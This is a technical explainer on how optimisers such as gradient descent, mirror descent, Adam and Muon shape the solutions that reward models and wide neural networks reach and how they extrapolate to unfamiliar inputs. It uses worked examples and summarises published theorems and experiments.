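Soudry and colleagues found that the loss falls at least as fast as 1/t, while for almost all datasets the error in direction shrinks only like 1/ln t. In the example, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 reaches a training gap of 1 after about 5 steps, a gap of 5 after about 300 and a gap of 10 after about 44,000. Each further unit of gap multiplies the total number of steps by about 2.7.

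If the weights start at (0.4, −0.2) instead of zero, the training gap still begins at zero and grows at the same rate. But the new pair (2, −1) starts with a gap of 1, and gradient descent never changes it, because the new pair is orthogonal to the training pair. This gap is a fifth of the training gap after 300 steps and a tenth after 44,000, but it would take more than 10⁴³ steps to become a hundredth. In theory the limiting direction doesn't depend on the starting point, but the starting point still affects how this pair is ranked, however long training lasts.

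Sun and colleagues proved that after t steps of mirror descent, the Bregman divergence between the max-margin direction and the current direction is at most a multiple of 1/(ln t)^(β−1). Going from 1,000 steps to a million doubles ln t, which divides this bound by 2 for gradient descent, by 4 for p = 3 and by only 1.4 for p = 1.5. They also proved that, for some potentials, a variant that divides the gradient by the loss and uses decreasing step sizes converges much faster, at a rate polynomial in t.

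Reward models often see their data only once, so their weights may still be far from any max-margin direction when training ends. The optimiser can still have an effect. With a single pair and a start at zero, p-GD reaches its final direction in the first step. With many pairs, the early direction reflects all of them instead of only the hardest, but the potential still determines how the gradient changes the weights. The max-margin theorems therefore may not predict which way a briefly trained model's scores will differ between optimisers.

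### When raters disagree

Separability requires the raters' choices to be consistent. If ten raters judge the pair with difference (1, 2) and seven prefer the first response, the total loss at a gap of g is 7 ln(1 + e^(−g)) + 3 ln(1 + e^g). This is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.7, at a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, so the weights no longer grow without limit.

This fixes the training gap but not the weights, because moving the weights along (2, −1) leaves that gap unchanged. The situation is the same as with squared error and a target of 0.85. When started at zero, p-GD gives the new pair a gap of −0.19 for p = 1.5, zero for p = 2 and +0.13 for p = 3. The proof from the previous section applies because it assumes only that all minima give the same training gaps.

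Only one set of weights minimises the loss if raters also judge the second pair. If six out of ten raters prefer the first response of the pair with difference (2, −1), the best gap for that pair is ln(6/4), or about 0.41. Only the weights (0.33, 0.26) give the best gap for both pairs. The loss is convex, so any optimiser that converges to a minimum reaches these weights, wherever it started. The resulting reward model gives a gap of 0.99 for a new pair with difference (3, 0).

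In general, the loss has one finite minimum if two conditions hold. First, every change in the weights must alter at least one training gap, so that no features are redundant. Second, every such change must reduce the gap of at least one labelled pair, so that the loss cannot keep falling in any direction. A linear layer with a few thousand fixed features and tens of thousands of inconsistently labelled pairs could easily meet both conditions. With enough training, its scores for unfamiliar text would then not depend on the optimiser. The conditions are much less likely to hold when a developer trains the whole language model, because it has far more parameters.

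Optimisers can still differ on the way to a shared minimum. In *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) trained a three-layer diagonal network on 300 examples with 100 features, enough data for a unique best fit. Starting near zero, gradient descent with a small step size took much longer to reach that fit than sign descent, a simpler method related to Adam, so stopping both early would have produced two different models.

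### Adam

Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent or p-GD. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its slopes g and one of their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ control how much weight the averages give to past values, and the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. The stability constant ε prevents division by zero. PyTorch, a widely used software library, sets β₁ to 0.9, β₂ to 0.999 and ε to 10⁻⁸ by default.

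When the slopes change slowly, m̂ is close to g and √v̂ is close to |g|. Each weight then moves by about η in the direction that lowers the loss, whether its slope is large or small. Sign descent moves each weight by exactly η in that direction, and it is steepest descent when a step's size is measured by its largest coordinate in absolute value.

The solution that steepest descent reaches is easier to describe under the Bradley-Terry loss than under squared error. For a closely related exponential loss, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent in any norm attains the largest possible margin in that norm, from any starting point and with any sufficiently small step size. AdaGrad is still an exception, because its scaling factors stay bounded as the gradients shrink, so the starting point and step size can have a lasting effect on its direction.

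Adam isn't exactly steepest descent, because it divides one average by another. But *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam without a stability constant reaches the maximum margin when the size of the weights is measured by the largest absolute weight. In the example, both weights again stay equal, so the new pair's gap is a third of the training gap. If the training gap is 5, the new pair's gap is +1.67, compared with zero for gradient descent.

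Adam's steps don't shrink with the gradient, so it can also approach its direction in polynomial time, depending on the step-size schedule. If a developer switches off both averages and uses a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.3 to the training gap, which passes 10 after 34 steps instead of 44,000. The max-margin description may therefore be more accurate for Adam than for gradient descent in short training runs.

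The stability constant eventually reverses this result. Once the slopes are much smaller than ε, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent with a very large step size. Its direction then drifts towards the Euclidean max-margin direction. In the example, the slopes fall to about 10⁻⁸ when the training gap is about 18, far beyond what a reward model needs to order a pair confidently. (In a network with billions of parameters, individual slopes can be much smaller to begin with, so the change could come earlier.)

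Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long the drift takes when the step size falls as t^(−a), with a between 1/3 and 1. Adam's steps come to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (ln(1/ε))^(1/(1−a)). By then the size of the weights is proportional to ln(1/ε), and Adam has to move them by a comparable amount to change their direction noticeably. But the gradients are now so small that the distance moved grows only with the logarithm of the accumulated step sizes, so the number of steps needed to come close to the Euclidean direction is a power of 1/ε.

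The experiments used eight artificial datasets, each with 64 examples and 128 features. With ε = 10⁻¹¹, Adam's steps eventually came within about 6 percent of scaled gradient steps. At that point, on average, 83 percent of the gap in Euclidean margin between the best classifier for the largest-weight norm and the best Euclidean classifier still remained. An optimiser's steps late in training can therefore be a poor guide to the model it has produced.

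The margin Adam maximises also depends on batch size. The results above assume that Adam uses all the training data at every step, whereas *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) analyses Adam with one example per step. On some specially constructed datasets, that version approaches the Euclidean max-margin direction. In general, it maximises a margin whose norm depends on the data. Signum, which takes the sign of the averaged gradient, approaches the largest-weight margin at any batch size. Reward model training uses batches between one example and the full dataset, so the theory doesn't establish a single norm for Adam in practice.

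Many developers use AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so stops the weights, and therefore the scores, from growing forever. Xie and Li linked AdamW to minimising the loss under a cap on the largest absolute weight. In the example, a cap of 2 would lead to weights of (2, 2), which point in the same direction as Adam's. The training gap would be 6 and the gap for the new pair would be 2.

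### Muon

Muon is a newer optimiser for weight matrices, which make up most of a language model. Any matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Muon keeps a running average M of the gradient matrices, writes it as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and sets all of them to 1:

W ← W − η UVᵀ

Muon approximates UVᵀ with a short series of matrix multiplications. This update moves the weights equally far in every direction that the gradient affects, even where the gradient is weak. Without the averaging, Muon is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis proved in 2025 that Muon maximises the margin in this norm on linear models.

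A small example shows that Adam and Muon can differ from each other as much as they differ from gradient descent. The weights and each pair's difference are two-by-two matrices, and the gap is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The weights start at zero, and the only training pair has a difference with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The new pair's difference has rows (1, −2) and (−2, 1), so it is orthogonal to the training pair's difference.

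| Optimiser | Rows of the weight matrix, up to scale | New pair's gap when the training gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 0 |
| Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | −0.33 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | +0.50 |

Adam keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries, so all four weights move by the same amount. The training matrix has singular values 3 and 1, and Muon makes them equal, which gives the identity matrix. All three models order the training pair correctly, but Adam's and Muon's make opposite predictions for the new pair.

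Muon would make no such difference in the linear layer that produces the reward. That layer is a matrix with a single row, so its only singular value is its Euclidean length. Muon would therefore step in the same direction as gradient descent, but with steps of constant length. Developers often train such parameters with Adam anyway and use Muon only for the larger matrices.

### Networks with several layers

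All the theorems so far concern linear models. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the results for Adam and Muon to networks in which multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. The paper covers ordinary classification, but its argument also applies to preferences, because the difference between two scores from such a network scales in the same way.

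They found the same norms as in the linear case, which are the largest absolute parameter for Adam and the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix for Muon. If a developer uses Muon for the matrices and Adam for the rest, the two norms combine. The ratio of the learning rates determines how much each norm counts, so changing just one learning rate can alter which solution training approaches.

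The conclusion is weaker than for linear models, because the direction that training approaches satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but another direction may have a larger margin. Gronich and Vardi assume that the parameters settle in some direction with a positive margin, that the steps are infinitely small, that the learning rate decays fast enough, and that Adam has no stability constant. The network must also be smooth, which excludes the common ReLU activation (zero for negative inputs, unchanged for positive ones) unless training meets a further condition.

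To test the theory, they trained two-layer networks to separate even from odd digits in 2,048 handwritten images. Normalised gradient descent produced the largest Euclidean margin, Muon produced the largest spectral margin, and Adam and Signum produced the largest margins under the max norm (the absolute value of the largest parameter). The same was true with ReLU, which the theorem does not cover. But they trained until the loss reached 10⁻⁸ and used a stability constant of only 10⁻²⁰. They measured margins on the training data and did not compare the networks' outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

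A margin defined on the parameters can also leave out part of the geometry. Jacobs and colleagues studied deep diagonal networks, in which each effective weight is a product of L parameters. Judging by the largest-parameter margin, the number of layers should make no difference to where Adam ends up. They combined steepest descent with mirror flow to describe the path more fully. In a steepest mirror flow, the dual variables follow a transformed version of the gradient, such as its signs.

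Under sign descent from tiny, equal starting values, an effective weight in an L-layer product moves at a speed proportional to |w|^((L−1)/L). In p-GD, the speed was proportional to |w|^(2−p), so sign descent has the potential of p = 1.5 for a two-layer product and p = 1.1 for a ten-layer one. Deeper networks should therefore favour sparser solutions. When Jacobs and colleagues trained diagonal networks with Adam on 80 examples generated by a sparse rule, the deeper network recovered the rule more closely. But the theorem about the closest fit doesn't carry over, because the signs of a gradient are generally not a combination of training inputs.

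The same analysis may explain why Adam often works better than gradient descent for adapting a pretrained network to a new task. Gradient descent changes products of small parameters slowly and can stay for a long time near points where the loss is almost flat. When Jacobs and colleagues adapted a pretrained image network to a new set of pictures with a small learning rate, stochastic gradient descent reached 19 percent accuracy and Adam reached 95 percent. With a larger, tuned learning rate, stochastic gradient descent reached 94 percent. Most of the original difference arose because stochastic gradient descent had not finished training, so comparing two optimisers' reward models requires that both fit the training pairs equally well.

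## Does the difference survive in wide neural networks?

In a linear model, the potential determines which perfect fit training reaches. A neural network isn't linear in its weights, and it usually has far more of them. When a two-layer network trains on squared error, making it wider removes the difference between gradient descent and many other kinds of mirror descent, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The difference returns if the optimiser's geometry changes over the very short distances that a wide network's weights move.

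### Lazy training and the kernel regime

A two-layer network with a single input number x computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x − b₁) + … + aₙσ(wₙx − bₙ) + d

Each of the n terms is a hidden unit, and n is the network's width. The input weights wₖ, biases bₖ, output weights aₖ and output bias d are trainable, and σ is a fixed function such as ReLU. A ReLU unit is zero on one side of its breakpoint, x = b/w, and a sloping straight line on the other.

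Suppose a network's output for some input has to rise by 1. If the network has one hidden unit, that unit's weights have to change a lot, but if it has 10,000, each output weight can move by roughly 1/10,000 and the small changes add up. Lazy training is when a very wide network fits the data this way, with each parameter hardly moving.

A first-order approximation then describes the network well. Write θ for the list of all parameters and θ₀ for their starting values:

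f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x, θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩

The right-hand side is a linear model whose features are the slopes of the output with respect to each parameter. These slopes are measured before training starts, so they never change. A network that behaves like this model throughout training is in the kernel regime. The kernel is a table containing the inner product of the feature lists for every pair of inputs. Each entry determines how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other.

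Lazy training and the kernel regime go together under gradient descent, but Liang and Montúfar (2024) found in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression* that one can occur without the other under mirror descent.

### Why width cancels a smooth potential

Liang and Montúfar's first result concerns potentials that apply the same function φ to each parameter's distance from its starting value and add up the results. The function must be twice continuously differentiable and have positive curvature everywhere. Examples are z², cosh(z) and the hyperbolic entropy.

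For such potentials, Liang and Montúfar proved that mirror flow on squared error moves no parameter further than a constant divided by √n. The training error falls exponentially, and the kernel's change during training shrinks to zero as the network widens. If mirror flow and gradient flow start from the same parameters, the difference between their final outputs at any given input also shrinks to zero, whether or not that input resembles the training data. The theorem holds for any number of input features.

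The proof first shows that training only the output weights gives nearly the same function as training everything. The slope of the output with respect to an output weight is the unit's activation, while the slope with respect to an input weight or bias is multiplied by the unit's output weight aₖ, which is about 1/√n at the start. The output weights therefore dominate the kernel. With the other parameters fixed, the network is a linear model, so by the theorem for the linear case, mirror flow ends at the perfect fit with the smallest Bregman divergence from its starting point.

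Near its starting point, however, every smooth convex function looks like a parabola:

φ(z) ≈ φ(0) + φ′(0)z + ½φ″(0)z²

The Bregman divergence drops the first two terms of φ's Taylor expansion. In a wide network, each weight moves so little that the remaining terms are close to gradient descent's own divergence multiplied by a constant, φ″(0). For example, if φ(z) = z² + |z|³ and a weight moves by 1/√n, where n is the network's width, the cubic term is 18 percent of the quadratic term at a width of 30 and 1.4 percent at a width of 4,860. The constant affects how fast the network learns but not where it ends up.

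The same effect appears in the running example, with training input (1, 2) and target 1, when we replace the model with the sum of n identical copies, each with its own two weights. Each copy then contributes only 1/n of the target. All weights start at zero, and the table gives the final score of the new input (2, −1).

| Potential | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (gradient descent) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
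| Square plus cube | +0.069 | +0.011 | +0.001 |
| Cube alone (p-GD with p = 3) | +0.153 | +0.153 | +0.153 |

The last row shows why the curvature condition matters. When p is above 2, as in |z|³, the function has zero curvature at zero, so it doesn't resemble a parabola however short the movement is. When p is below 2, the curvature at zero is infinite. The theorem therefore covers p-GD only when p = 2, and p-GD produced most of the differences in the earlier linear examples.

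The effect of p is less clear in real networks than in this example, because p-GD normally measures weights from zero, not from their starting values. In a wide network, the output weights typically start at random values of about 1/√n and move by only about 1/n. For most of these weights, the potential's curvature would hardly change during training, which may weaken the effect of p. Liang and Montúfar extended their theorem to potentials measured from zero, for networks whose biases start within a bounded range, but they kept the curvature condition.

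An experiment tested the theorem by training ReLU networks with 4,860 hidden units on five data points, using three potentials: the square, the square plus the cube, and the square plus the fourth power. The three learned curves agreed, and even the parameters' paths during training were nearly the same.

### The curve these optimisers learn

If all these optimisers learn the same function, an earlier result for gradient descent partly describes how that function behaves beyond the data. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) shows that, among the functions that fit the data, a wide ReLU network with one input learns roughly the one whose change from the initial function bends least. The paper measures bending by the squared second derivative, with a weight that depends on how the network is initialised.

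If the breakpoints start evenly spread and the initial output is zero, the result is a natural cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that doesn't bend at its ends. With weights and biases drawn from a standard normal distribution, the penalty for a given bend is proportional to (1 + x²)², so it is 100 times as large at x = 3 as at x = 0. Jin and Montúfar also found that stopping training early gives approximately a smoothing spline, which passes near the data points instead of through them.

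Their result required either subtracting a particular straight line from the training labels or adding a direct linear connection from the input to the output. There was no practical way to calculate that line. Liang and Montúfar removed the need for either step and found two further penalties.

Let h(x) be the change that training makes to the network's output. Suppose the input weights start at 1 or −1 and the biases start between −B and B, with density p(x) and average square E[b²]. In the limit of infinite width, training picks the h that fits the data and has the smallest sum of three terms:

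curvature = ∫ h″(x)² / p(x) dx

end slopes = (h′(+∞) + h′(−∞))²

overall shape = (B(h′(+∞) − h′(−∞)) − (h(B) + h(−B)))² / E[b²]

The first term discourages bending, especially where there are few breakpoints. The second favours slopes at the two ends that are equal in size and opposite in sign. The third favours a U shape if the curve lies above zero and an upside-down U if it lies below.

Consider a single training example, x = 0 with label 1, and biases spread evenly between −1 and 1. The network's output starts at zero everywhere. A flat line at 1 would fit the data with no curvature and no slope, but its overall-shape penalty is 12. The minimum is

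h(x) = 1 + |x|³/4 between −1 and 1, and h(x) = 0.5 + 0.75|x| outside

This curve has penalties of 3 for curvature, 0 for end slope and 3 for overall shape, for a total of 6. At x = 3 the network outputs 2.75, although the only label it trained on was 1. With a label of −1 it would output −2.75. As the width grows, any potential that meets the theorem's conditions leads to the same numbers, so this extrapolation comes from the architecture and the initialisation.

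Liang and Montúfar showed the effect of the last two penalties by adding the same constant to all five training labels, with constants from +2.5 down to −3.5. This changed the shape of the learned curve rather than only moving it up or down. The networks learned U shapes from data above zero and upside-down U shapes from data below it. They learned the natural cubic spline only for particular labels.

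Training such a network on ratings from 0 to 4 could therefore produce a different extrapolation than training it on the same ratings recorded as −2 to 2. The Bradley-Terry loss avoids this problem because it uses only score differences.

### Potentials scaled to the width

A potential can also change shape over very short distances. For their second result, Liang and Montúfar multiplied every movement by the width before applying φ:

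Φ(θ) = [φ(n × movement of θ₁) + φ(n × movement of θ₂) + …] / n²

A parameter that moves by 1/n now contributes φ(1)/n², so widening the network no longer limits φ to the range where it is approximately quadratic. With this scaling, the square-plus-cube potential in the table would give +0.069 for any number of copies.

Training is still lazy, because no parameter moves further than a constant divided by n, but it generally leaves the kernel regime. Under mirror flow, each parameter's contribution to the kernel is divided by the potential's curvature at that parameter, and this curvature now changes substantially during training. Liang and Montúfar measured large kernel changes in networks trained with the two potentials that have a cube or fourth power. Networks trained with the plain square stayed in the kernel regime because scaling doesn't alter that potential.

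For one input and units that compute the absolute value |wx − b| instead of a ReLU, they found that training minimises

∫ D(h″(x) / 2p(x), 0) p(x) dx

where D is the Bregman divergence of φ. The initialisation, through p(x), still determines where along the x-axis the curve can bend cheaply. The potential determines which sizes of curvature are cheap.

For example, a curve can make the same total change in slope with a curvature of 2 over a short stretch or a curvature of 1 over a stretch twice as long. With biases spread evenly between −1 and 1, the sharper bend has twice the total penalty if the penalty is the square of the curvature, three times if it is the square plus the cube, and five times if it is the square plus the fourth power. Higher powers therefore produce curves that spread their bending more evenly. As the power approaches 1, the curve comes close to straight lines between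 the data points.

Liang and Montúfar trained absolute-value networks with 4,860 units on four data points. As predicted, the three scaled potentials produced visibly different curves through the same points.

This theorem has narrower conditions than the first one. The starting biases must lie in a bounded range, and φ must contain a large enough multiple of z². The size needed depends on the rest of φ, the training data and the initialisation, though equal parts of the square and the higher power were enough in the experiments. For ReLU units, Liang and Montúfar could not find a closed formula for the learned function. They show that training is still lazy with several inputs, but do not describe the resulting function.

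A developer works with one network of one width, so whether a potential is "scaled" depends partly on how one describes it. The practical question is whether the potential's curvature changes noticeably over the distance the weights travel.

### Beyond the last breakpoint

There is a limit to what any optimiser can change in a two-layer network of this kind. To the right of the rightmost breakpoint, every ReLU unit is either zero or a straight line. A sum of straight lines is a straight line, so for all larger inputs

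f(x) = sx + c

for some slope s and height c. The same argument works on the left, and for absolute-value units. In lazy training the breakpoints hardly move, so the initialisation largely fixes the range in which the curve can bend. Outside it, the geometry can change only s and c.

If two inputs lie beyond the right-hand end, the sign of s alone determines how the network ranks them. Networks trained with different optimisers can therefore rank them differently only if one learns a rising line and the other a falling or flat one.

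The table shows how much the geometry changes this line for the single training example used above. It applies the formula for scaled potentials to an absolute-value network, using equal parts of the square and the higher power, as in the experiments.

| Scaled potential | Slope beyond x = 1 | Output at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| Square plus cube | 1.63 | 4.88 |
| Square plus fourth power | 1.72 | 5.17 |

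The three networks' outputs differ by up to 0.67 at x = 3 and by up to 2.2 at x = 10, but all three rank larger inputs higher. Switching from ReLU to absolute-value units has a bigger effect here than the choice among these potentials, since the ReLU network's output at x = 3 was 2.75.

With several inputs, each unit has a flat boundary instead of a breakpoint. For any line out from the origin, some boundaries run almost parallel to it and cross it very far away, so the output only approaches a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied two-layer ReLU networks in the kernel regime, trained by gradient descent on squared error. They showed that the slope at a distance t from the origin differs from its final value by at most a constant multiple of 1/t.

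In the experiments, the networks' outputs became almost linear as soon as the inputs left the range of the training data. Beyond that range, a straight line accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the outputs. This held across various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes.

Such a network cannot continue a quadratic or a cosine beyond its data. It can continue a straight-line rule correctly, but Xu and colleagues proved this only for training data that cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input feature constant during training, or restricted some features to negative values, the errors outside the training range were much larger. Their practical example of missing feature combinations is a photo collection where camels appear only in deserts.

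Straight-line extrapolation comes from units like ReLU and doesn't hold for all neural networks. A tanh unit, for instance, levels off far from zero, so a two-layer network of tanh units approaches a constant along any line from the origin.

### Adam in very wide networks

Liang and Montúfar's theorem doesn't apply to Adam, because Adam is not mirror descent with a fixed potential. Adam also doesn't turn into gradient descent just because each weight moves only a short distance. In the example with n copies, Adam moves all the weights by the same amount, so the new input scores +0.33 whether there is one copy or a hundred.

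Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, derived the infinite-width limits of optimisers that process each parameter's slopes separately, a class that includes Adam and sign descent. They kept the number of training steps fixed while the width grew. For smooth activations, they found the same two possibilities as for gradient descent. Either the hidden features change during training, or they stay fixed and the outputs follow a rule that resembles a kernel. (They expect the results to hold for ReLU as well.)

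Two very wide networks with fixed features can learn different functions from the same data if one trains with Adam and the other with gradient descent. A step of gradient descent changes the outputs by a linear function of the current errors, so doubling every error doubles the change. Under Adam, the change is a nonlinear function of the current and past errors. For sign descent with one example per step, the rule simplifies to a fixed kernel applied to the sign of the error. With larger batches the rule doesn't simplify this way, so the learned function can depend on the batch size even in the limit of tiny steps, whereas the function learned by gradient descent does not.

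This conclusion depends on how Adam's stability constant scales with the network's width. The slope for each parameter shrinks as the network widens, so with an unchanged constant Adam would turn into gradient descent with momentum, much as it does very late in training. Yang and Littwin prevent this by multiplying the slopes by a power of the width, which is equivalent to shrinking the constant. This rescaling plays the same role as scaling the potential in mirror descent.

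The optimiser can also determine whether the features change at all. Yang and Littwin considered networks with PyTorch's default scaling, trained at the largest learning rate that remains stable as the width grows. Gradient descent stays in the kernel regime, while Adam learns new features if its stability constant is ignored. A developer who switches between them may therefore change whether the network learns new features as well as the geometry, and either change could cause differences in scores on unfamiliar text.

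The fixed-feature limit also leaves out something essential to reward models. In that limit pretraining is useless, because fine-tuning a pretrained network gives the same result as fine-tuning a randomly initialised one. Reward models start from pretrained language models precisely because pretraining helps. (Whether fine-tuning keeps a language model close to a linear approximation around its pretrained weights is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

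Other work on Adam in very wide networks mostly doesn't describe the function the network learns. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) constructs a kernel for a modified Adam, which replaces the running average of squared slopes with its expected value because the original would need infinite memory. In *Long-Time Behavior of Zero-Noise Mean-Field Adam*, Huffman and Cohen (2026) studied a limit in which a distribution of parameters represents infinitely many neurons. They proved that an idealised, continuous version of Adam approaches a set of resting states under certain conditions, and checked those conditions for a regularised two-layer network. The theorem doesn't identify one of the many possible resting states.

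### When training goes beyond the lazy phase

A wide network trained with squared error can finish training after its weights have moved only a tiny distance. With the Bradley-Terry loss and consistent preferences, the weights grow for as long as training continues, so they must eventually leave the region where the potential is approximately quadratic.

Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) analysed this late phase in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*. They considered deep classifiers that are trained on an exponential loss and whose outputs scale with their parameters as Gronich and Vardi assumed. Mirror flow also approaches a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, and the potential's shape far from zero again determines which margin. The difference between potentials therefore survives in nonlinear networks that train for long enough.

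The potentials also led to different hidden features. In one experiment, Jacobs and Montúfar trained two-layer networks on labels from another network, the teacher. The hyperbolic entropy concentrated the weights on a few neurons that matched the teacher's. With a potential based on the cube, the network also learned the teacher's directions but kept many more neurons active. Gradient descent left many small weights spread around zero. Networks that rely on different features could well disagree on text where those features no longer occur together. However, these results concern margins and neurons, not outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

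Reaching this phase can take extremely long, and exponentially long for some potentials. In the linear example in the previous section, gradient descent needed about 44,000 steps to reach a training gap of 10. In a wide enough network, each weight would still have moved only slightly by then. Liang and Montúfar proved their theorem only for squared error, but the parabola argument should also apply to the Bradley-Terry loss while the weights move that little. For a reward model trained on its data only once, a smooth potential might therefore make almost no difference, even if it would determine the result after much longer training.

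## Do deep networks trained with different optimisers behave differently on unfamiliar inputs?

Deep networks trained on the same data with different optimisers often behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, but no optimiser does best in every test. Networks learn the patterns in the training data in different orders depending on the optimiser, and whether a particular order helps depends on which patterns still hold in the new inputs. In many comparisons, one optimiser was better tuned or reached a lower training loss, so its networks may have done better for reasons unrelated to the optimiser's geometry.

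### Mirror descent on familiar images

The main experiments with mirror descent on deep networks used test images of the same kind as the training images. They can show that the potential changes the solution, but they can't show how the network behaves on unfamiliar images.

In a linear model, mirror descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models* (Azizan, Lale and Hassibi, 2021) proved that this is approximately true of nonlinear networks if training starts close enough to a perfect fit. A network with far more parameters than training examples has so many perfect fits that a random starting point is probably near one.

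They then trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They ran p-GD with p = 1.01, 2, 3 and 10 from eight random starting points and stopped when the network classified every training image correctly. Each of the 32 networks ended closer to its starting point than any of the others did, as measured by the divergence of its own potential. From one starting point, for example, gradient descent's divergence was 562 for the network trained with p = 2 and 1,240 for the one trained with p = 3. The divergence for p = 3 was 107 for the first network and 53.5 for the second. A closer perfect fit may exist, since they could compare only the networks they had trained.

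High values of p also gave better accuracy on new photographs than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is the case p = 2, and SGD did better than p = 1.01. Sun and colleagues later used p-GD to train four types of network, again on CIFAR-10, all to 100 percent accuracy on the training images. The table gives the networks' average percentage accuracy on new images over five trials.

| Network | p = 1.1 | p = 2 (SGD) | p = 3 | p = 10 |
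|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 88.19 | 90.15 | 90.85 | 88.78 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.63 | 93.90 | 94.01 | 93.55 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 91.16 | 91.97 | 93.23 | 92.60 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 91.21 | 92.75 | 94.07 | 92.97 |

The best value was p = 3 in all four networks. Its lead over SGD is smaller than the variation between trials for ResNet-18, but several times that variation for the other three. Sun and colleagues' theory did not predict this, because it describes which solution a potential favours in a linear model, not which solution will classify new images better. They were surprised that p = 1.1, which produced the sparsest networks, did worst every time.

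On ResNet-18, p = 10 beat SGD in the first study but lost to it in the second, so other training details must also affect the ranking. Sun and colleagues used a fixed set of hyperparameters (settings such as the step size) instead of tuning them for each value of p. Azizan and colleagues used step sizes small enough to keep training stable, 0.01 for SGD and one billionth for p = 10.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues showed that step size can affect accuracy on new data. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice with the same potential (p = 1.5), once with ordinary steps and once with steps divided by the loss. Accuracy on new digits was 97.65 percent with ordinary steps and 98.37 percent with divided steps. The second network had reached a much lower training loss in the same number of passes through the data.

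### Earlier comparisons of Adam and SGD

In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) found that Adam and similar optimisers often made faster progress in training than SGD but did worse on new data.

In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to distribution shift, in which the test data differ in kind from the training data. They evaluated more than 20,000 image and text classifiers, searching widely over hyperparameters. Classifiers trained with Adam and its relatives did worse on the shifted data than those trained with SGD, though the two groups did about equally well on familiar data.

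### Misleading features

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, reached the opposite conclusion for data with a misleading feature, one that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Response length could be such a feature for a reward model.

In one experiment, a two-layer network had to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and twos. During training, every zero had a small red patch in the corner and every one or two had a green patch. When the colours were then swapped, the network trained with Adam still classified 86 percent of the digits correctly, compared with 66.6 percent for the one trained with SGD. Both had trained until the loss reached 0.005, so a difference in training progress cannot explain the gap. However, each optimiser was tested at only one learning rate, and the accuracies are reported without any measure of variation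 between runs.

Vasudeva and colleagues attribute the difference to simplicity bias, the tendency of a training procedure to learn the strongest or simplest patterns first. They also trained a linear model on the same task. The SGD network agreed with it on 95.5 percent of the test images and the Adam network on 84 percent, which suggests that the SGD network had learned something closer to a linear rule.

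They proved a version of this for a two-layer ReLU network that separates one cluster of points on the left from two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary between the classes is bent. Gradient descent produces a straight boundary that ignores the vertical coordinate, while sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, produces a bent one. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss. Simulations kept the output weights fixed but used limited data and an ordinary classification loss. Adam's boundary was again more bent than gradient descent's, but its accuracy was less than one percentage point higher. Adam's boundary was less bent when it used small batches.

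Their best-controlled experiment used artificial data in which a complicated rule based on eight binary features determined the label. A ninth, misleading feature matched the label 90 percent of the time. The researchers tuned each optimiser's learning rate, averaged over five random seeds and compared the networks at similar training losses. To find out what each network had learned, they retrained only its last layer to reproduce the complicated rule. The correlation with the correct output was 0.87 for Adam and 0.51 for SGD. For the misleading feature, the correlations were 0.36 for Adam and 0.78 for SGD.

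They also fine-tuned pretrained networks on four public benchmarks. For each, they divided the test data into groups, such as waterbirds photographed on land, and recorded the network's accuracy on its worst group. The table gives averages over four runs, in percent, with standard deviations.

| Benchmark and task | Misleading feature | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
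| CelebA: hair colour | Gender | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Mentions of demographic groups | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |

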